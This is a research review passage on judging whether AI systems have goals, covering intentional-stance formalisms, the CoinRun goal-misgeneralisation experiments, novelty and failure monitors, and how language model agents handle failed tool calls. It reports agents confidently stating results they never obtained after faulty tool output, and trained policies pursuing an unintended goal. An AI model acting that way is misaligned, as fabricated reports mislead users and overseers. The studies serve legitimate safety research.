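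So far, the observer has looked only at behaviour. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a machine's internal states could consistently stand for beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden. The observer assigns to each internal state a set of probabilities about the hidden part. Whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the probabilities assigned to that state must be the ones that Bayes' rule gives. The machine's output must also always be the best action for those probabilities and some reward.

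Their example uses a decision problem that Sondik published in 1978. The machine's whole state is one number, m, between 0 and 1. It outputs action 1 when m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. If m is 0.5 and the machine receives signal 1, its rule gives the new state

9/5 − 72/(5 × 0.5 + 60) = 0.648

Nothing in this formula refers to probabilities. But suppose m is the probability that some hidden object is in condition A. In Sondik's problem, after action 2, an object that was equally likely to be in either condition is in condition A with probability 0.45. Signal 1 then appears with probability 0.9 in condition A and 0.4 otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of condition A is

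(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

The two numbers agree, as they do for every state and signal. If the machine receives signal 2 twice instead, m falls to 0.12 and then to about 0.105, and the machine switches to action 1. Its rule never changes, so it is a frozen policy, but it carries a state forward.

An interpretation can pass this test without predicting better than a mechanical description would. The beliefs it attributes to the machine can also be false, since the machine might be connected to a world quite unlike Sondik's. Like the beliefs, the reward is part of the interpretation, and the machine never observes it.

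The worry that such tests are too easy also arises with *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). Virgo and colleagues use a simpler kind of belief, which covers only what is possible, not how probable it is. The observer decides which conditions count as good, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. They prove that if a system can keep conditions good indefinitely from at least one starting point, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently.

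That includes a doorstop. It has just one state, so the belief assigned to it can never change, and Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial. A detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, is at the other extreme. Bennett's thermostat is close to the doorstop because its two beliefs are almost the same. When the boiler is on, the room may be anywhere from 66 degrees to just under 70, and when it is off, anywhere from just over 66 to 70. Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a measure of how trivial an interpretation is, which one would need to draw a line between the doorstop and the detective.

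Finding goals by inspecting a trained network is harder than checking a machine that has one number inside. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify a network's task from its connection strengths. The program did no better than chance. They infer that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different connection strengths can serve the same goal. One unsuccessful program is weak evidence for that, as they partly admit, but it shows that access to the internals may not be enough.

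### Behaving as if it had a goal

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ignore a system's internal states. They ask whether the system behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, and take no position on whether a "true" agent needs anything more. Their observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. To attribute a goal, the observer supposes an environment and a success signal that the system doesn't receive, then checks whether the system's behaviour gives the highest possible probability of succeeding at least once.

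This can produce odd beliefs. Suppose an agent needs only one success, and its first move succeeds nine times out of ten. The agent can't tell whether that move succeeded. If it did, move A would bring a second success, and if it failed, move B would bring the first. The agent should choose B, because a second success wouldn't help it. An observer judging by behaviour can then say that the agent believes its first move failed, although that was unlikely. McGregor and colleagues call this way of updating beliefs "value-laden filtering", because it assumes at each step that the goal is still unachieved.

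They also prove that every policy without randomness is the only best policy for some combination of goal and environment. One can always suppose an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour permanently prevents it from achieving the goal. The frozen DQN, the lectern and the blind corridor plan all have a goal in this sense. In the more technical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), they say this calls into question whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose.

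The theorem is less damaging to Orseau and colleagues than it sounds. A goal of doing exactly what the table says takes at least as many bits to write down as the table, so it saves nothing and wouldn't win the comparison on the grid. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks Dennett's idea that the stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. Their test identifies which attributions are consistent with the behaviour, but deciding which of those are worth making requires a further criterion, such as length or predictive success.

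### When a score can register monitoring

Suppose the mouse's usual way to the cheese leads through a door that is nearly always open. One day the door is shut, and the mouse can't see this. A mouse that only reacts to its position will push against the door, find itself in the same cell, and push again forever. A mouse that monitors outcomes will push once, register that it hasn't moved, and go round another way. Whenever the door is open, the two mice behave identically and get the same score.

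Even with the door shut, the second mouse's behavior may not raise its score. It pushes once and turns once in the same cell. If the observer models each move as depending only on the cell, this looks like a coin toss, and by MacDermott and colleagues' measure the two moves add nothing at best. If the model also includes whether the last push failed, both moves make sense for a mouse that wants cheese, and each can add as much as 0.69. So the measure can detect the mouse's memory of failure only if the observer includes that memory among the variables.

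Orseau and colleagues' general definitions are broader, letting both agents and devices respond to the whole history of inputs and moves. They also allow for agents that learn about their surroundings as they go, whereas the hypothetical agents in the maze already knew where the walls were.

Kenton and colleagues test for learning, by asking whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. A mouse that changed its policy after many days with the door shut would pass, but a system that raised an alarm and kept the same policy would not. MacDermott and colleagues object that the same mouse can pass or fail, depending on whether the modeller includes separate variables for the rules that govern its behaviour and surroundings. This is an example of the claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that two plausible choices of causal variables can lead to opposite answers.

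| Approach | What the observer examines | Monitoring that can affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | One path, with its inputs | Any that changes the path, if the hypotheses include memory |
| MacDermott and colleagues | How moves depend on the situation | Any that changes the moves, if the situation includes memory |
| Kenton and colleagues | Whether the policy adapts when actions have new effects | Learning from results |
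| Biehl and Virgo | Internal states and outputs | Any that uses the machine's internal state |
| McGregor and colleagues | Responses to every possible sequence of inputs | Any that would change a response |

A machine can pass Biehl and Virgo's test without monitoring outcomes. Their approach looks the most promising for detecting monitoring, because monitoring an outcome requires an earlier expectation and they test what a machine carries forward. But Sondik's machine would pass even though it never compares an expected signal with the one that arrived. It only has a formula for its next state, and the expectation is part of the interpretation.

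Their test also doesn't cover inputs that are impossible according to the beliefs assigned to the machine. Bayes' rule gives no answer for such an input, and Biehl and Virgo place no constraint on what the machine does next. It could sound an alarm, start again or carry on as if nothing had happened, and the interpretation would be equally consistent. A mouse that was certain the door was open would be in this position after its first push.

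## A game character that runs past the coin

When two goals predict the same behaviour, an observer can tell them apart only by changing the situation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this with a trained game character in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and found that it was not heading for the coin, which it had been rewarded for reaching in training.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the goal of each level is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". The coin is the only source of reward. The character starts at the far left and dies if it runs into any obstacle. A program generates the levels, so trainers can have a network practise on as many different ones as they like.

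That statement of the goal includes both an object and a place. In training the two were always together, because the coin lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The network learned to get there competently. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin at a random spot that the character could reach. The character still ran, jumped and dodged monsters, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

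They called this goal misgeneralisation, which means a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Getting stuck or running into a monster would have been a failure of capability instead.

### How often it missed

A character running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, trained a character on 100,000 levels, and it got the moved coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and dropping right got the coin in 55.50%. The trained character's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the whole difference. When the researchers watched it play, it kept moving to the right, past the coin, and did not seek it out.

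Langosco and colleagues found that the character did far better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of its training levels, and better still when that share was higher. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), coins spread evenly over the last fifth of each training level were enough for the character to find coins anywhere. So a network of this kind can learn to look for the coin, but the original training didn't require it to.

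How much variety a network needs in training depends on the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was nearly always in one corner. Standard training produced mice that ran to the corner unless at least about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a second task, where the cheese was usually on a dish, it was enough for 1% of the levels to have the cheese off the dish.

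They also proved that including a few training levels that distinguish the two goals may not be enough to correct the policy. Suppose the reward per level runs from 0 to 1, and the two goals require different behavior in a fraction α of the training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 in each of those levels, so on average it loses at most α. If training stops improving a policy once it is within α of the best possible average reward, the policy can keep pursuing the wrong goal.

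Their remedy was to let a second program choose the training levels, favouring those where the policy fell furthest short of the best possible score. This made levels with the cheese away from the corner more common in training. When these made up only 1% of the levels available to the program, every version of the method taught the mouse to go to the cheese. But the method needs a good estimate of the best possible score, and in a harder task with keys and chests, one version did worse than standard training.

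### What an observer could have predicted

Everything the character did in training fitted a desire for the coin and a desire to reach the end equally well. Before anyone moved the coin, an observer who followed Dennett's procedure would most naturally have attributed the desire for the coin, because the designers had made the coin the object of the game and nothing else earned a reward. In the odds calculation used for the walker on the grid, each training level multiplies the odds between the two goals by exactly 1, so the observer could not have learned which was right however many levels they watched.

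The changed levels do help separate the two explanations, but a missed coin is much stronger evidence than a collected one. Suppose a character that was after the coin would get it in 95% of levels, and one that merely ran right would get it in 55.5%, like the random program. Each coin collected then multiplies the odds in favour of "running right" by 0.555/0.95, or 0.58, while each coin missed multiplies them by 0.445/0.05, or 8.9. One miss therefore outweighs four collected coins, and the character in the 2023 replication missed the coin in about two of every five levels.

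Even "it wants to reach the end" was not quite accurate. Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the character could run through it. If the character had been heading for the wall, it should have stopped there or come back. It reached the wall 114 times, and every time it ran through and kept going right.

The network also has a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses this estimate to improve the policy. The estimate was highest just in front of the end wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to it. So the character ran away from the place where the critic's estimate peaked. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find a single goal represented inside a network.

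Dennett could reply that "it wants the coin" was false all along. On his view, whether an attribution succeeds is an objective matter, and presumably depends partly on how the system would behave if somebody moved the coin. This seems right, but it doesn't help an observer who has seen only the training levels. A historical view like Butlin's has the same problem here as with the habitual rat, since on that view the character's goal might still be the coin it now ignores.

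Moving right may not be a goal at all. A rule such as "go right, and jump when something is in the way" might cover most of what the character does, and Bennett would then see no need to mention a goal. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a policy earning little reward while following a path that is more probable, by Orseau and colleagues' calculation, for an agent than for a device. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never define how little reward counts. Langosco and colleagues made the calculation for a small grid maze, not for CoinRun. In the maze, a path to the goal's old position scored 14.1 as an agent's and 30 as a device's, where a lower score means more probable. The maze is a better case for a misplaced goal than CoinRun because a walker in a maze often has to turn away from its destination to reach it.

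### Does an attributed goal carry over?

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much the intentional stance can contribute here. Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous depend on predicting what a system will do in circumstances nobody has observed, usually on the grounds that it will be an agent with the wrong goal. Critics of the stance reply that if "agent" just means something whose behaviour the stance predicts well, calling a system an agent gives no reason to expect the predictions to hold in new circumstances. The reason has to come from something else, such as how the system works inside, trends across many systems, or the kinds of solution that training tends to find.

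Defenders of the intentional stance accept most of this, but reply that an observer can require an attribution to predict new behaviour as well as fit past behaviour. Finding one that does both requires assumptions about the system's internal workings and training. In their view, those assumptions explain why a particular attribution keeps predicting behaviour in new situations, but the stance still defines what it is to be an agent.

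CoinRun supports the critics on prediction, since nothing in the training behaviour favoured the goal that later fit the character's behaviour on the changed levels. But the defenders can point out that the intentional stance was only partly wrong, because an observer who expected the character to pursue some goal competently and dodge monsters on the way was right about the changed levels too.

### How little behaviour can prove

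In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out exactly how much an observer can infer from behaviour alone. They generously assume that the system acts as if it had a model of what causes what, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's actions in the training environment. They also assume that the system always takes the action that is best according to its model, and that the observer knows what counts as a good result.

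Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40% of patients are at level 1. At that level, B works for every patient and A for half of them. Now suppose all patients start taking a second drug that sets their blood pressure to level 1. Which treatment will the system choose?

For the 40% who were already at level 1, nothing has changed. B works for all of them and A for half, which gives B a lead of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Nobody has seen what either treatment does for the other 60% at their new blood pressure. The system's model may imply that only B works for them, or that only A does. B's total advantage, as the system's model rates it, could therefore be anywhere from

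0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

to

0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

This range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. With the same success rates at level 1, the observer could be sure of B only if more than two-thirds of patients had been at that level from the start.

Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out an action after a known change of this kind. Watching the system in several environments narrows the range. If the system learns only that something has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any action.

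The problem gets worse when the observer is unsure of the goal. The system may have adopted its own measure of success in training, as the CoinRun character seems to have done. If the observer assumes nothing about how that measure relates to the official one, they can't conclude anything about new situations from the system's behaviour. Assuming that the system's own measure registers at least 90% of official successes helps a little. In the medical example, B's advantage could then be as low as −0.64, but no lower.

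In CoinRun, the two measures agreed perfectly in training, but every training level had the coin at the end. By the reasoning of the medical example, the familiar share was zero, so an observer could not rule anything out.

These limits describe the worst case, and real networks often do better. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results, though by this reasoning it would guarantee almost nothing. A network's behavior depends on which of the many possible solutions its training tends to produce, and on this point the critics of the intentional stance have the stronger case.

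### Predicting goals from training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 networks to reach coloured shapes, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some networks trained on one object and others on two in succession. Brown and Young then put each network in mazes containing two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

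The networks' choices were orderly, even though nothing in training had prepared them for such choices. For each network, Brown and Young gave each of the 24 objects a single score. The scores correctly predicted which object the network chose more often in 89.7% of the pairs left out of the calculation. Values from the first stage of training often survived the second, even when the second stage rewarded something different. With a simple model of how values change during training, Brown and Young could also predict a network's preferences fairly accurately from its training history.

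This is roughly what the defenders asked for. The scores work like desires and summarise many choices, and the training history explains where the scores come from. But the history has to be specific. Brown and Young's networks tended to follow shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Asking what a rational agent ought to want would not have revealed which feature the networks would follow in either case.

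Few policies are small enough to read directly, but *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes one that is. The policy is a decision tree, a series of questions about the nearby squares, and it was trained with its goal always in the same corner. One could see from the tree, before any test, that the policy had not learned to find the goal in general. When the goal or the hazards moved, it got stuck. This was a failure of capability, so the tree showed that the policy would fail, not that it would pursue a different goal.

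### How a novelty detector works

If nobody can be sure what a policy will do in an unfamiliar situation, it would help to know when the policy is in one. A novelty detector scores how unlike the training data an observation is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

The Deep SVDD method trains a separate network f to map familiar observations to points close to a fixed centre c. The score of a new observation x is the distance from f(x) to c. An observation unlike any in training should land further from c. Engineers usually set the threshold for an alarm from the training scores. If 5% of training screens score above it, about one familiar screen in twenty will cause a false alarm. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more unfamiliar screens. With robots, engineers often need to judge a whole run. Most of the failure detectors tested in *Deployment-Time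 Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) add up the scores from each step and compare the running total with a threshold.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried this on CoinRun itself. They trained one character with the coin at the end of each level and another, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first character then played 1,000 levels in which the coin had been moved, and whenever an alarm went off, the expert chose the first character's next move.

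Trinh and colleagues' first alarms measured how unsure the character was about its next move. Asking for help improved its results, but it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. Deep SVDD did somewhat better, especially when it used the network's internal activity instead of the raw screen. But they found no link between the coin's appearance and these requests either, and asking at random moments worked about as well.

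To find out what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the changed levels to decide when to request help. One received the screen image, and it requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The other received only the internal activity of the character's network. It requested help less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and relied on ledges, where coins often lay, rather than on the coin itself. They concluded that the character's network probably does not represent the coin at all. The network received every pixel of the coin but had apparently learned to ignore it, whereas Dennett expected a richly connected device to notice changes in its surroundings.

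*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control, in 19 tasks that included CoinRun. Its results for novelty detection were no more encouraging. Simple measures of the policy's confidence clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10 of the tasks. No method came first in more than three tasks, and asking for help at random was again among the strongest methods.

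### An unfamiliar level and a missed coin

Even a perfect novelty detector would not show whether the character had missed the coin. The table compares such a detector with a perfect check on whether the character got the coin.

| What happens | Novelty detector | Check on the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Usual level, character gets the coin | Silent | Silent |
| Usual level, character hits a monster | Silent | Alarm |
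| Strange new background, character gets the coin | Alarm | Silent |
| Moved coin, character hits it by accident | Alarm | Silent |
| Moved coin, character runs past it | Alarm when the coin appears | Alarm after the miss |

In the last row both alarms go off, but only the first comes in time to prevent the miss.

Many practical monitors detect neither novelty nor failure directly. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one that checks a frozen robot policy for stalling. It raises an alarm if the arm has almost stopped moving after the time by which most successful runs have finished. In 400 test runs, it caught all 208 failures but also went off in 18% of the successes. It would be little use in CoinRun, where the character is moving briskly when it passes the coin.

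A check on the coin also needs a standard to compare results with, and the character may not have the right one. If its goal is to get as far right as possible, running past the coin is not an error by that standard. Its critic's estimates could trigger an alarm, as DQN's could, but they are highest at the end wall, so the alarm would probably go off there, far past the coin. To detect that the character has missed the coin, a monitor needs the designers' goal, which the network failed to learn.

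### More of an agent, or only more reliable?

Greater reliability is not in itself a sign of greater agency. Asking for help made the CoinRun character more successful, but so did asking at random, and nobody would say that random requests made it more of an agent. Sheng and colleagues found something similar with robots. On a hammering task, the only one of four where intervening clearly helped, moving the arm back to an earlier position after a stall alarm raised success by 14.9 percentage points. Doing the same at a fixed time, without any monitoring, raised it by 15.3.

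A novelty alarm that hands control to an expert doesn't change the character, which still runs right whenever it is in control. The goal of getting the coin predicts the behavior of the character and expert together better than it predicts the character's behavior alone, but that improvement comes from the expert.

A check on the coin could do more if the character itself used the result. Suppose the check made it turn back after running past the coin. "It wants the coin" would then predict a move to the left, which "it runs right" rules out, so the character would be a better candidate for having that goal. The check would have changed what it pursues and how persistently. Still, the character that trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level finds them anywhere without checking. By Dennett's standard, it is nearly as good a candidate for wanting the coin, at least until something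 makes it overshoot.

A system can also ask for help for a purpose. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained an exploring robot on records of 134 earlier runs. The training rewarded requests that led to more explored ground, penalised needless ones, and took later rewards into account. The robot also learned to forecast how far it would get alone and how much a person's help would achieve. It made more progress per request than a robot with a fixed alarm, which called for help whenever it moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. On Butlin's account, the trained robot's requests are actions because it learned to make them for what they lead to, while the fixed alarm's requests are not actions, even when both robots call for help at the same moment.

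## A language model agent that reads the results of its own actions

A frozen DQN kept no record of the results of its moves. The network in a language model agent is usually frozen during use too, but a program around it adds every action and its result to a record, which the network receives as input.

A language model is a network trained to continue text. It gives a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next, and a program picks one of these, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Engineers turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a search engine or a computer's command line. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), which compares these agents with brains, divides each agent into the learned model, the tools, and an engineered "runtime" that connects the two.

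1. The runtime puts together a transcript containing the task, a description of the tools and everything that has happened so far.
2. The model continues the transcript with some reasoning and a tool call, such as a command to save the report in a certain folder.
3. The runtime carries out the command and adds the result to the transcript. The folder is read-only, so the result is an error message.
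4. The model continues the longer transcript, perhaps with a command to save the report somewhere else.

The cycle repeats until the model finishes or the runtime stops it. If hₜ is the transcript at step t, the model produces the action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | hₜ). The runtime then adds the action and its result, oₜ:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + aₜ + oₜ

The policy π is the same at every step, and the model relearns nothing. Its next action can still change because h has changed.

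A digger wasp with such a transcript would have a record of her last inspection of the burrow each time she came out. The transcript can also hold an expectation. If the model writes that the report will now be in the folder, and the next result contradicts this, its input contains both the expectation and the result. A frozen policy could therefore monitor outcomes and detect errors without any change to its connections.

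The agent retains what it learns this way only as long as the transcript lasts. If the runtime starts a blank transcript without a saved note, the model may well try the read-only folder again. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) objects to calling such agents curious, because they change how they sample from a fixed distribution instead of updating a predictive model. This is true of the network's weights. But the transcript could contain a written account of how the environment works, which the agent corrects as it goes, so the objection depends on whether agents actually keep and use such an account.

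### Failed actions, with and without an error message

A result in the transcript is only state feedback until the agent compares it with what the action should have brought about. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) deliberately broke tools to test how often agents make this comparison. Six models, none among the strongest now available, worked through 24 tasks in simulated settings such as a travel-booking service and a share-trading platform. Most of the 1,920 trials were designed so that one tool call would go wrong once.

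Three of the four faults produced an error message because the call timed out, the tool was missing, or the tool rejected one of the agent's inputs as unknown. In the fourth, the call appeared to succeed but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item. Another language model, which didn't know whether there had been a fault, judged from the agent's next words whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

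| What happened to the call | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended as a normal run did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing went wrong | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| It timed out | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| The tool was missing | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| The tool rejected an input | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| It returned a wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The last column gives the share of runs that left the simulated setting in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so only the missing tool clearly did harm by this measure. The wrong values had little effect because an agent that reads a wrong number may still take the right actions, though it then reports the wrong number to the user.

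An error message reports a problem the tool has already detected, so the agent only has to read it. The agent must detect a wrong value itself, for example by noticing that a car's fuel level is higher than its tank can hold. The agents did this far more often than they raised false alarms, but they missed 41% of the wrong values. That figure includes any wrong values an agent noticed but didn't mention, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

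Kraishan also told two of the models to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. This made no clear difference to detection of wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. In earlier work that Kraishan cites, a short warning helped models that only had to judge a single output. A general instruction to check may have less effect on an agent in the middle of a task because the agent also has a plan to carry out.

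An agent that accepts bad data from a tool can go on to fabricate results. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6% to 26% of runs with faulty tools ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. The failure began when the agent first accepted the bad data, before it had retried anything or drifted from its task.

The record that is supposed to reveal an error can also make the agent more likely to repeat it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites experiments on very small models in which a record of a failed call raised the probability of repeating the call from 0.06 to 0.54. A description of the failure, written by the runtime, removed 76% of that effect. A network trained to continue text may repeat a failed call because it treats its own past action as a pattern to continue.

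### Noticing a change without adapting to it

An agent can notice that something is wrong and still do nothing useful about it. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took command-line tasks that a model had already solved, found an assumption the solution relied on, and made it false, for example by making a folder read-only. The task stayed the same and remained solvable, but they didn't tell the agent about the change. Across 140 pairs of original and altered versions, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%.

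Telling the agents in advance what had changed recovered about 72% of the loss. So the agents could usually cope with the new conditions once they knew about them, and much of their difficulty was in turning the evidence into a new plan. For example, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change in almost the same share of runs, 80.6% and 80.0%. But GPT-5.5 went on to identify the cause in 78.5% of runs and revise its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Models that adapted badly more often retried what had already failed.

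A model acquires the skill of adapting within a transcript during training. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary tasks, and it then solved 56.9% of ordinary test tasks and 11.1% of changed ones. When they used an equally large training set in which half the tasks were changed, it solved 56.2% of the ordinary test tasks and 27.6% of the changed ones. Both models were frozen during the test, but the second had learned a fixed rule that made better use of what happened.

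This complicates Räz's argument about hard-wired programs. Räz denied agency to a program that switches its response after a failure, because its designers had specified a response to every possible history. A frozen language model also has fixed probabilities for its response to every possible transcript, but it learned them, and nobody specified what it should do on finding this folder read-only.

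Newer models still miss changes. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents had to work out what influenced outcomes in a simulated environment that later changed. In 36.3% of the relevant episodes, they gave identical assessments before and after the change. For GPT-6-Luna, the figure was 65.6%.

Engländer (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, reports a related failure to use unexpected information. Agents working on command-line tasks came across a ready-made solution in 79% to 81% of runs, but used it in only 37% to 50% of cases. In another set of tasks, agents found documentation for a command that would return the complete solution in over 90% of runs, but used the command in under 7%. Engländer concludes that the agents lack curiosity about their environment. That may be right, but an agent that regards using a ready-made solution as cheating would also leave it alone. The behaviour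 is evidence against saying that the agent "wants to finish the task by any means", though one could attribute other goals to it.

### Where the control sits

Whether these agents monitor their results depends partly on which component one means. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* calls the boundary between model and runtime a "Cartesian cut", after Descartes' division between mind and body. In many of these systems, the runtime controls when the system stops, how often it retries, what it stores and which actions it permits. This information reaches the model only if the runtime writes it into the transcript.

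According to the same paper, prediction in brains evolved to help control the body, and the parts that predict are densely connected to the parts that act, remember and correct. By contrast, engineers train a language model to predict text first and give it control afterwards. This arrangement lets them log what the agent does and restrict its tools, but it also means a small change to the format of the transcript can noticeably change the agent's behaviour.

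Adding a check to the runtime can work much better than relying on the model. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that unguarded agents gave wrong answers in 74.0% of tests with silently wrong data. Attaching a warning to the suspect value reduced this only to 70.1%. The rate fell to 18.2% when the instructions also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", and to 1.7% when the runtime withheld the suspect value. Agents whose suspect values were withheld mostly declined to answer rather than finding the right answer another way.

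The robot arm in *RoboAda* raised the same problem, because the program that compared commanded and actual movements was outside the policy. In a language model agent, even the memory is outside the network. The network alone is a fixed function from text to text and carries nothing over from one transcript to the next. The network and runtime together have a memory and can respond to their own failures, so they are the better candidate for an agent that monitors results.

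### A grid, a goal and a useless key

In the experiments on failed tools, an agent may miss its goal because it overlooked something or because it was never very committed to the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which there is much less to overlook. GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, received a text map of a grid showing the walls, the model's position and a goal square. At each step, the model reasoned and then moved up, down, left or right.

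The agent attempted each of 300 grids ten times. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells and from open rooms to mazes. The agent could always see the whole grid, partly because language models often do badly when they can see only part of one, and it would then be hard to distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness. The agent therefore had little need to remember or monitor anything.

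Arghal and colleagues compared each move with the moves on a shortest path to the goal. The share of optimal moves was 97.3% on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It was 100% on open grids and 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The CoinRun character would have failed this kind of test because it ran right wherever the coin was.

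The next three grids each contained a key. In the first, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal. But it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

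In the third grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. This result is compatible with the agent having the goal square as its only goal, because both paths serve that goal equally well and something else has to determine which one it takes.

The grid without a door is harder to reconcile with that claim. If only the goal square mattered to the agent, its mistakes should have nothing to do with the key. How surprising the 75% is depends on where the key was. Suppose random mistakes would go towards the key half the time, while an agent that was also drawn to keys would make 75% of its mistakes in their direction. Each mistake towards the key then multiplies the odds that the agent is drawn to keys by 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, and every other mistake halves them. After 20 mistakes, 15 of them towards the key, the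 odds have risen about 14-fold. A comparison with Orseau and colleagues' hypothetical agents would miss this evidence, because those agents made their mistakes at random.

"It wants the goal square" is still a very good summary, since it predicts where nearly every run ends. But the detours count against the claim that the agent wants only the goal square, and they have at least three possible explanations. The agent may have a second, weaker desire for keys. It may want only the goal but wrongly believe that the key could help, since its instructions explained what keys and doors do. Or seeing a key may simply trigger a move towards it, much as the lever triggered pressing in the overtrained rats. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from text about games to associate keys with progress, and that this association competes with the goal in its instructions.

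An experimenter could try to separate these explanations by telling the agent that the key does nothing, or that picking it up lowers its score. A false belief should disappear once the agent has the right information. If the detours continued even when picking up the key lowered the score, they would look more like a habit.

### Reading a map from the network's activity

Arghal and colleagues also trained a "probe", a small separate network, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each cell was open, a wall, the goal or the agent's own position. It identified about 70% of cells correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions, less than two cells away on average even in the largest grids, but it was much worse at finding walls. The probe was most accurate just before the model began to reason about its move, at 75%, and its accuracy fell to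 60% by the end of the reasoning.

These maps can help distinguish a mistaken agent from one without a goal, because a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the map the agent is using. On average, 57.9% of the non-optimal moves would have been optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that many of the agent's failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches must be coincidence, though, because in open space two of the four moves are often optimal.

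An observer who used the real grid instead of the decoded maps would also have predicted the agent better overall. Averaged over the grid sizes, 86.9% of its moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded one. Dennett's rule of attributing to a system whatever relevant truths it has had the chance to learn therefore gave slightly better predictions here than the probe did. The decoded maps did better than the real grid when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

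Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after. Longer plans were easier to predict before the reasoning, when the probe got the first five moves right in 7.3% of runs. Random guessing would do so in only 0.1%, but that is a weak baseline because routes through a grid contain straight stretches that are easy to guess.

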